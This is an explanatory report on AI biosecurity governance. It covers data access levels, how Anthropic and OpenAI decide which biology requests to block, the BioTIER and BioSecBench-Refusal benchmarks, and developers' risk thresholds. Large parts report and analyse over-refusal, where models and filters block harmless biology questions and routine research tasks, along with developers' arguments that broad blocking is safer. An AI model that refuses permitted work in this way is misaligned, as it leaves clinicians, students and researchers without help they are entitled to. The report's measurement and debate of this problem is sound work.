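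Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues make the more modest claim that researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering supported data controls against harmful uses of AI. Researchers could support such controls in general without agreeing on the five levels or on which data belong in each.

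The authors want objective rules, and they criticise existing research policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet their definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They acknowledge that the definitions need more work, and suggest that the Board specify which viral families, types of data and quantities belong at each level. Scientists would then be checking their work against a list again, but one designed for AI training that covers types and quantities of data as well as names.

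### Objections to data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires their proposal, argues that this exception would be hardest to apply in the first weeks of an outbreak, when it would matter most.

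Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus enters human cells. Vaccine companies used such data to choose their candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Many of these studies might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

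The Board could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would lift the restrictions, such as confirmed spread between people, so that no panel would have to meet. But an automatic rule would release the data just when the virus was new and few people had immunity. The blog post similarly argues that openness is most valuable when the security case for restriction is strongest. Given how quickly vaccine developers used the data in 2020, a rule that favours openness in an outbreak seems better.

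*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports concerns that restrictions would impede research and international collaboration, and notes that WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *From capability uplift to capability governance* warns that overly broad restrictions may slow the AI tools needed in an outbreak. Even plain genome sequences of many viruses would come under BDL-1, so the effect on research would depend heavily on how easily researchers could get the managed access proposed for that level.

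Exempting existing data makes the proposal less disruptive but limits what it can achieve. Public databases already hold many viral sequences, and nobody can recall them. Some experts cited in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* doubt that excluding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise well enough from sequences alone.

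The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 partly support Bloomfield and colleagues, since both models did worse on viruses when trained without viral data. However, the developers removed whole groups of existing sequences, so the results don't show how much difference it would make to restrict only new data, or to restrict functional measurements while leaving most sequences public. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep needing large datasets, which gives data controls some prospect of working. Experiments that add or remove one type of data at a time, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, could show which data matter most.

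Training a large model inside a trusted research environment would also need far more computing power than most existing environments provide. Small laboratories could not pay for it, so the authors want Congress to fund a shared platform. They admit that some of the security methods they list are immature, and that hiding sensitive data throughout a research process may be impossible. Other countries would eventually need to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all the others.

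*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* instead proposes using data sensitivity as one of two triggers for reviewing a model. Developers would have to weigh risks and benefits before training if they expected the model to have a dangerous capability or planned to train it on sensitive biological data. Most biological models would meet neither condition, so developers could proceed without delay. The review would also cover a model that becomes dangerous without restricted data, provided its developers can foresee the capability.

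## Deciding which biology questions a model should refuse

Even a model trained on carefully filtered data will be able to answer many biology questions, so its developer has to decide which ones it should refuse. Refusing every question that mentions a listed agent would block much of the model's use in medicine and teaching. It would also let some dangerous requests through, since a person can ask for help making a virus spread more easily without naming the virus.

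### Two harmless questions

Suppose a clinician asks which antibiotics to give a patient who may have inhaled anthrax spores. Anthrax is in the CDC's Category A, so an agent-based rule would block the question. A task-based rule would allow it, because treating a patient is legitimate whatever the disease.

Suppose a brewer asks how to grow a larger batch of yeast without contaminating it. Brewer's yeast is on none of the official lists, so an agent-based rule would allow the question. A task-based rule might make the model refuse, if the rule prohibited help with growing microbes in large quantities and made no exception for brewing.

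How well a task-based rule works depends on how well it describes the tasks. In practice, it usually has to consider the activity, the kind of organism and the amount of detail requested together. Explaining why a vaccine protects people is different from giving step-by-step laboratory instructions, even if both concern the same virus.

The right rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking would misuse the answer, *H* the extra harm the answer would make possible, and *B* the benefit of answering an honest user. Refusing is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If *H* is a million times *B*, refusing is better whenever *p* is above about one in a million.

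Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the comparison shows why a developer worried about mass deaths might refuse questions that almost everyone asks for good reasons. The developer can refuse less often by checking who the user is, which lowers *p*, or by refusing only where *H* is large. For the clinician's question, *H* is close to zero because advice on antibiotics does not help anyone carry out an attack.

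### How Anthropic decides what to block

Anthropic has moved between narrow and broad blocking. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying the company wanted to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses and was not trying to block every one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions.

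*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) explains the change. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant uplift. The company did not yet have a more precise way to separate harmful questions from harmless ones. It thought waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

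The blocking relies on classifiers that check both what users ask Fable 5 to do and what it produces. When a classifier detects a biology task that Anthropic wants to block, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities. The user may still get an answer through this "fallback", as Anthropic calls it, but from a model that would be less useful to an attacker.

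Each classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules that distinguish allowed from blocked content. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then created new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests.

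Anthropic blocks clearly harmful content and dual-use content, and allows clearly harmless content. As a precaution, it also blocks requests that fall between dual-use and clearly harmless, even though they are very probably harmless. It calls this category a safety margin. At launch the margin covered most ordinary biology. The August update made it much smaller, so users should now be able to get help with interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and studying biology. Healthcare professionals should also get more help with clinical tasks, which probably include the question about anthrax treatment.

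As of August, Fable 5 still fell back to Opus 5 on dual-use requests, in which Anthropic included virology, toxicology and molecular design. These are fields of work rather than agents on an official list, so a virologist studying a harmless virus could be blocked when a doctor asking about a select agent would not be.

Anthropic defends this caution by noting that useful research can require dangerous materials. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also argues that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

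In the company's own tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This is a large improvement for users, but the figure counts all fallbacks together. Readers cannot tell from it how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one did.

### OpenAI's traffic lights and approved uses

OpenAI sorted biological content into three colour-coded categories when it released ChatGPT agent in 2025. The agent could browse the web and carry out research in several steps. Teran describes the scheme for NTI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. OpenAI blocked "red" content, meaning direct requests for help developing biological weapons. It usually gave only a general answer to "yellow" content, which could be dangerous but might have a legitimate scientific use. It normally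 allowed "green" content, such as basic scientific explanations.

In this scheme, the colour depends on what the user wants to do. A general answer to a yellow question may satisfy a student but will often be useless to a scientist who needs to know why an experiment failed.

According to Teran, OpenAI had concluded that someone would need weeks or months of help from an AI system to make a biological weapon. So in addition to judging individual answers, it monitored accounts for persistent suspicious use, and could suspend them or, in extreme cases, contact the police. Such monitoring lets a developer be less strict about a single ambiguous question, because a person with harmful intentions would have to ask many more.

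OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan published in June 2026, says that permitted uses for approved institutions do not include designing, planning, carrying out or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research. It takes its definition of that research from the executive order of May 2025 "or any successor U.S. government framework".

OpenAI thus took its boundary from a rule about the results of research rather than a list of agents. The policy that the US government issued in July 2026 probably counts as a successor, in which case OpenAI's definition changed automatically. This keeps the company's rule consistent with the government's, but it also means OpenAI has to interpret the terms that scientists have criticised as vague.

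### Wider access for vetted researchers

Both companies give some researchers fewer restrictions after checking who they are. In May 2025, Anthropic let certain users work with its models without classifiers restricting the output. Staff manually checked whether these users' organisations were legitimate, whether the users complied with company policy and how well they protected information.

Anthropic later turned such exceptions into separate products. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company offers Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted organisations. Life scientists can apply for access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology.

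Anthropic tested both versions on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The benchmark is not specific to biology, so the small gap is a poor guide to how much help a virologist loses because of the safeguards.

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in *Expanding support for scientists*, but said that people working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models. Anthropic was setting up an access programme for Mythos-class models with the US government, and the first participants had just enrolled. In September, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

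OpenAI similarly offers a less restricted version of its services to certain institutions that have service agreements with it. It considers an applicant's governance, biosafety and security controls, among other things, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI's 2026 plan also provides access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, for defensive work such as developing diagnostic tests and medicines. OpenAI can monitor how these institutions use the model and can narrow or withdraw their access.

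Vetting reduces the chance of misuse, but it favours researchers whose institutions can satisfy the checks. A small laboratory may do equally valuable work without a service agreement or a security department. Researchers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic once had to suspend access to Mythos 5 because of export controls, and restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

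### BioTIER: 542 questions put to 52 models

Developers' descriptions of their rules do not show how consistently the models follow them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues tested this for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and published the results in *BioTIER* in July 2026.

Fifteen specialists in fields such as virology and microbiology, all with doctorates, wrote 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if the reviewers agreed. The researchers divided the prompts into three risk sets.

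| Risk set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer, according to Marshall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance (CA) | 249 | A narrow range of topics with the highest risk | Nobody except researchers vetted to test the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (BD) | 149 | Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology (RB) | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

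The researchers sorted the prompts into sets by topic and potential for misuse, not by the legal status of the agents involved. They used a secondary tag to mark the CA and BD prompts that involve select agents. Some prompts name no agent, so that a model cannot do well just by recognising names.

The tag would let a developer keep tighter restrictions on select agents even for verified scientists. This is a better use of the list than refusing every question that mentions a listed agent. A developer could ask a scientist for evidence that their laboratory is registered to hold the agent.

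The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times per model, without tools. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's filter blocked it or if it lacked the specific information requested. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer. Three other AI models graded most of the responses, and all three agreed in about 96% of cases.

Each model refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the CA and BD sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and three Claude Opus models refused between 94% and 96%. Most of OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok reasoning models refused between about 65% and 80%. Older, smaller and open-weight models made up most of the lower half, and the highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%.

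Refusal rates could differ greatly between models from the same developer. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of these prompts, because the company reserves its strongest protections for its most capable models. This can be sensible, since a weak model's answers may add little to what an attacker could already do. A model with a low refusal rate is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than a stricter, more capable one.

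### What the strictest models refused by mistake

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The models that refused harmless prompts most often were among the strictest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while the other strict Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. On average, Sonnet 4.6 answered about 14 of the 398 prompts it should have refused and refused about 34 of the 144 it should have answered.

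The strictest models differ in how often they refuse harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 1.5 percentage points fewer of the risky prompts than Sonnet 4.6, but answered about ten points more of the harmless ones. Developers can therefore reduce over-refusal without giving up much protection, at least as this benchmark measures it.

The mistaken refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were concentrated in subjects close to the boundary. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set cover such subjects, including basic questions about virology, biosafety and biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict near the boundary but do not restrict biology in general. This strictness will affect a virology student much more than someone studying photosynthesis.

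The researchers also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. This matters for teaching, where most questions are conceptual.

The harmless prompts were generally shorter and more conceptual than the risky ones. A model might therefore separate the two groups partly by style, and do worse on the long, technical but harmless questions that professional scientists often ask.

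### Changes within a few weeks

On 2 July 2026, the researchers repeated the test on four of the models, with the same prompts and grading. Three of the four had changed substantially since May.

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | Risky prompts refused on 2 July | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
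| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

The share of harmless prompts that each of the four models answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Gemini's improvement is encouraging because Google got it to refuse many more risky questions while still answering almost as many harmless ones. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, up from none in May.

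Developers can evidently change what a model refuses without changing its name, so a refusal rate applies to the date of the test. If a regulator or customer relies on a test from the month of release, the developer may have strengthened or weakened the safeguards since then.

BioTIER measures refusal, not real-world uplift. The researchers did not grade the quality of the answers, which can be wrong or incomplete. They describe their results as an upper limit on the information a user could get, for the questions they tested. They tested only single questions, not longer conversations, and acknowledge that experts' decisions about what belongs in each set are partly subjective.

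Two foundations, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, funded the work, and several AI companies helped cover its costs. The researchers say that none of the funders influenced the prompts or the analysis.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: ordinary research and hidden hazards

A BioTIER prompt contains everything a model needs to judge it. But scientists increasingly give AI systems whole projects, with data files to analyse and software to run, and a hazard may not be obvious from the instructions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI systems handle such work. It was also published in July, by researchers at the US biotechnology firms American Wetware and LatchBio.

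Their benchmark contains 61 routine tasks and 46 hazardous ones, written by 14 specialists. The routine tasks are based on published research. One is to design small proteins that attach to a cobra toxin, which resembles developing an antivenom. The hazardous tasks are fictional but look like normal research, and a system has to analyse the supplied material to discover the danger.

The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. These systems refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Claude Opus models were the strictest with both.

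In this test, the systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 (where 1 is perfect). Wintermute and colleagues think this is because the companies' filters react to the wording of a request. A system that could distinguish tasks by their biology would refuse many hazardous tasks and few routine ones.

The correlation alone does not prove this, because systems that differed only in caution would produce the same pattern. The source of the refusals is more informative. Most came from filters that blocked the request before the model processed it. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

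The researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen". This helps explain why systems refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The result shows that the filters depend heavily on wording, but they may do better on everyday requests because some people who want dangerous help will ask for it openly.

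Letting a model reason about the danger may help it refuse hazardous tasks. In a second version of the test, the researchers asked the models only to judge whether to accept each task. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked to carry them out. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few responses reflected the models' own judgement.

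Over-refusal also does more harm when a project has many steps. If a filter wrongly blocks each step of a ten-step project 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An error rate that seems tolerable for single questions can therefore stop about 40% of such projects.

### Why the two benchmarks give different pictures

| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
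|---|---|---|
| What the researchers tested | Single questions | Research tasks, most of them with data files |
| Where the danger appears | In the text of the prompt | In the material supplied with the task |
| Share of risky items refused | 5.6% to 96.4% | 1% to 62% |
| Share of legitimate items refused | Close to 0% to 23.7% | 7% to 74% |

The strictest models do much better on BioTIER than on BioSecBench-Refusal, partly because recognising a dangerous question is easier than finding a danger in data. A developer that reported only the BioTIER result would overstate how well its safeguards handle research projects.

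The benchmarks also define legitimate work differently. BioTIER's harmless set contains questions that a model should answer for anyone. Wintermute and colleagues use routine tasks to measure how strict a system is, and say these tasks are not perfectly safe. Some would probably fall into BioTIER's dual-use set, which a model should not help general users with. A biologist would see such a refusal as an obstacle to publishable research.

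Experts have to settle who the user is before they can say whether a refusal was a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues similarly argue that a consumer chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

### Researchers' complaints and the developers' replies

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers when Anthropic released Fable 5, because they had learned that it would redirect some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery, so the people it was meant to help were among those most likely to have their questions redirected.

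Anthropic replied in August that it had expected to frustrate legitimate users. It had accepted many false alarms in the short term because misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic. It admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised to solve this through vetted access. OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

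Scientists also worry that a block will make them look suspicious. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that being blocked does not in itself mean that a user has broken the rules. This assurance matters when a classifier deliberately blocks requests that are very probably harmless.

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research on pathogens or toxins that it considered potentially harmful. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, objected in *Science* that many of the experiments, and perhaps all, were essentially basic biology, according to the Greek Dnews report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Scientists often study mutations that already occur in nature to learn how a virus causes disease.

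Anthropic said that in every case these scientists had tried to get around its restrictions. It did not claim that they wanted to make weapons. Such attempts are a reasonable cause for concern, but they are weak evidence of harmful intent if the restrictions also block ordinary research, because honest scientists then have a motive to make them too.

Basic research can also be dual-use, so Andersen's objection does not settle whether a model should help with the work. In Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said the company was always balancing developing models that speed up medicine against the need to limit risk in how it releases them.

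Developers can count the requests they block, but they still lack good evidence about the effects and can only estimate how much harm they prevent or how much research they delay. Marshall and colleagues plan to study whether models' answers to risky questions are accurate enough to be useful, and how much over-refusal hinders legitimate users.

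## How AI risk thresholds refer to listed agents

Capability thresholds can determine whether a developer may release a model or even continue to train it, so they matter earlier than refusals, which limit what users can get from a finished model. A threshold has to describe biological danger in a sentence or two. OpenAI describes its highest threshold partly by comparison with the CDC's Category A, a group of agents the agency chose for planning a medical stockpile.

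### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches *High* if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The assistance is counterfactual if it lets the novice do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

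A model reaches *Critical* if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector, for example one "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". It also reaches *Critical* if, once someone has connected it to the necessary equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention.

OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High without safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model rated Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, and says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Whether work on a model may continue could therefore depend on a disputed judgement about whether some agent is comparable to "Class A".

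OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to official lists twice. "Class A" evidently means Category A, although the CDC doesn't use the word "class". "Regulated" seems to refer to legal lists such as the select agent list, but OpenAI doesn't specify a list or a country. The two terms cover different agents. The select agent list includes plant diseases, so a model that made a regulated plant pathogen unaided would be Critical if the threshold is read literally. OpenAI probably had worse dangers in mind, since it defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

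### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the policy, which OpenAI (2023) published as a beta, had four levels and also covered radiological and nuclear threats. The 2025 version kept only the top two levels, moved some abilities between them and dropped others.

| What the model can do | Level in December 2023 | Level in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts create a known threat | Medium | None |
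| Help people with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
| Help anyone at all create a known threat | Critical | High |
| Enable an expert to develop a novel threat | High | None, unless the threat is highly dangerous |
| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| Make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | Critical | Critical |

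The change in the fourth row is probably the most important. In 2023, OpenAI treated the ability to create even a weak novel threat as an early sign that catastrophic ones might follow, against which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker or wouldn't exist. The 2025 policy has no formal warning level for that ability. A model that could help experts create novel threats might well reach High anyway because of what it could do for novices, but the policy doesn't guarantee it.

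The comparison with "Class A" barely changed between the two versions. The 2023 version refers to a novel threat "on the scale of" a Class A agent, and the 2025 version to one "of the severity of" such an agent. Both say it could cause millions of deaths.

OpenAI may soon replace this wording. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The reference to the CDC dates from 2023, as does much of the policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain what Critical means. OpenAI was still classifying models as High or Critical in November, so the comparison was apparently still in use.

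### What "Class A" could mean

OpenAI describes a Class A agent as having "high mortality, ease of transmission". But CDC staff gave three of the six Category A diseases (anthrax, botulism and tularemia) a zero for person-to-person spread. If "transmission" means spread between people, half of the category doesn't fit OpenAI's description.

A disease that spreads from person to person can do far more harm than one that doesn't. Suppose an attack infects 1,000 people. If they can't infect anyone else, the total stays at 1,000. If each patient infects two others and nothing interrupts the spread, the tenth round of spread alone will infect about a million people.

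OpenAI may have been loosely summarising the CDC's definition. The CDC describes Category A agents on its website as ones that "can be easily disseminated or transmitted from person to person", so an agent can qualify because an attacker could expose many people at once, even if none of them would infect anyone else. This reading makes OpenAI's reference more accurate, but it also brings in agents for which it is much harder to explain how they could kill millions of people.

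Another reply is that OpenAI only meant to indicate a scale of severity. The phrase "of the severity of" supports this, and the comparison is only an example. This seems the best reading, but publicity and stockpile needs also influenced the CDC's ratings, so Category A doesn't correspond to one level of severity. Evaluators would still have to choose which Category A agent to compare against.

A new agent might kill most of the people exposed to it but not spread between them. It would fall short of Critical if evaluators followed OpenAI's explanation and took "transmission" to mean spread between people. It could qualify under the CDC's definition if it was easy to disseminate. If evaluators considered only severity, they would have to estimate how many people it could kill and decide how many deaths were enough. OpenAI mentions millions in its explanation of Critical, but only thousands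 in its definition of severe harm.

The word "novel" is also hard to apply. The CDC didn't rank engineered agents, so Category A contains none to compare a new one with, and evaluators would have to guess how the CDC would have rated an agent that doesn't exist. OpenAI could avoid these problems by replacing the reference to the CDC with the properties or number of deaths it has in mind.

### Where "known" ends and "novel" begins

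OpenAI does not tie the word "known" to a list either. Its High threshold concerns attacks with "known reference-class threats", which it does not name. The CDC's Category B includes common causes of food poisoning, which are known biological threats but would be unlikely to kill thousands of people in an attack.

A modified version of a listed agent is the hardest case to classify. Suppose researchers alter a listed virus so that the existing vaccine protects people less well. The species is known, but this version is new. If a model could help only experts make it, the model's risk level would depend on whether the virus counted as a known or a novel threat. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, so the model would reach neither of OpenAI's thresholds if the virus counted as known, but would be Critical if it counted as a highly dangerous novel threat.

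The clause on automated production avoids the problem by covering both regulated and novel threats. The two groups can overlap, as with the laboratory-made SARS hybrids that the CDC listed in 2021.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the policies of three developers and sort possible attacks by the attacker's skill and the type of agent. They group enhanced agents with novel ones when the attacker is an expert team, and match both to the developers' upper thresholds. This is reasonable, but it is the researchers' own interpretation, and the developers haven't said they agree.

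OpenAI's 2023 explanation suggests another solution. If novel threats are especially worrying because defences against them are weak, evaluators could ask whether existing vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests would work against the modified agent. If the modification didn't affect how well they worked, the agent would still count as "known". However, some natural agents have no vaccine or treatment either, so this test would measure how well society can defend itself, and a developer that adopted it might do better to state that explicitly.

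A threat can also be new because of its method. A model might find a new way to produce a known agent, and "threat vector" could mean either the agent or the means of attack. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary that accompanied the policy, describes a Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". That description could include a new method, but the comparison with a CDC agent suggests a new organism or toxin.

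### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their thresholds

Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't refer to an agent list in the biological thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and its upper threshold, CB-2, concerns help for more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Google DeepMind has one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

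| Threshold | Who receives the help | Harm or threat described | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the process is automated | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated or novel one made automatically | "CDC Class A" |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
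| Anthropic CB-2 | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams | Weapons with potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes | COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | "Reference scenarios" |

Anthropic calls CB-1 "non-novel" weapons production and CB-2 "novel" weapons production, but its definitions distinguish them by the attackers' skill and the amount of damage. A known agent that could do far more damage than COVID-19 would fit the definition of CB-2 but not its title. CB-2 also seems to require more harm than OpenAI's Critical threshold. COVID-19 killed millions of people, about the scale OpenAI mentions, while Anthropic requires the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

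Comparing a weapon with the COVID-19 pandemic has an advantage over comparing it with a listed agent, because people know roughly how much damage the pandemic did, and that doesn't depend on how an agency classified microbes. But the pandemic caused deaths, long illnesses, school closures and economic losses, and Anthropic's definition doesn't specify which of these to count.

Anthropic's thresholds also cover more of the steps in an attack than OpenAI's High threshold. They refer to creating or obtaining weapons *and* deploying them, while High refers only to creating a threat. A model that helped a novice make an agent but gave no useful advice on using it might therefore reach High without reaching CB-1.

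Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't require evaluators to define novelty, because a known agent and a new one count equally if they would add the same expected harm. But evaluators do have to know what the reference scenarios are and how much harm is "severe". Google DeepMind (2025) has updated its framework since the version that Anterola and colleagues quote, adding another kind of capability level in certain domains in April 2026.

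These three companies aren't representative of all developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in only nine of twelve published safety policies, according to a review cited by Anterola and colleagues. METR concluded that each policy set out a different approach to managing risk.

### Anthropic's doubts about its own wording

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic said of CB-1 that it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It also said that the wording of CB-2, taken at face value, would mean that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons.

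Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks its policy addresses, and decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It expected to revise the wording. The literal reading is probably too broad, because help with routine parts of a project could be "significant" to an expert team without making a catastrophe noticeably more likely. But if a developer can set the literal reading aside after testing a model, outsiders can't use the published threshold to predict what it will decide.

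The current policy also leaves more to judgement than earlier versions did. Anterola and colleagues report that it no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had passed a threshold. Instead, the developer should make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood that individuals or small teams will cause catastrophic harm.

OpenAI's High threshold has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, points out that the threshold doesn't specify what share of novices a model has to enable, which could be anywhere from 0.01% to all of them.

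OpenAI is more precise about the baseline, which it sets at the tools available in 2021. In a hypothetical example, 20% of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 35% with today's free tools and 36% with a new model. The new model's rate is 16 percentage points above the 2021 baseline but only one point above the rate with today's free tools. Fixing the baseline at 2021 prevents the standard from slipping, as it would if each generation of models became part of the baseline for the next. It also means that a model can reach High even when withholding it would make little difference to an attacker.

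### Which models have reached each level

OpenAI first applied the High level to biology as a precaution. The 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* likewise says OpenAI was "treating" all three versions of that model as High.

The wording had become firmer by November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, both models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. They also meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a headline calling a model "Critical" may not refer to biology.

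| Developer and model | Date of assessment | Lower biological threshold | Upper biological threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Met | Not met |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Treated as passed, provisionally | Not passed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not reached | No such threshold |

The developers use different definitions and assessed their models up to a year apart, so the table doesn't rank the models by danger. Anthropic first declared that a model had passed CB-1 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, also as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore adopted stronger safeguards before they were sure they needed them.

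A model's risk level doesn't depend on how often it refuses. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of risky biological knowledge, compared with 29.2% for Astra. OpenAI rated it High and relies on restricted access to make up for its lower refusal rate.

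OpenAI's evidence on the Critical level is newer and more limited. Anterola and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI had not yet put this threshold into practice in its published evaluations. By November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had separate sections for evaluations of High and Critical biological capabilities.

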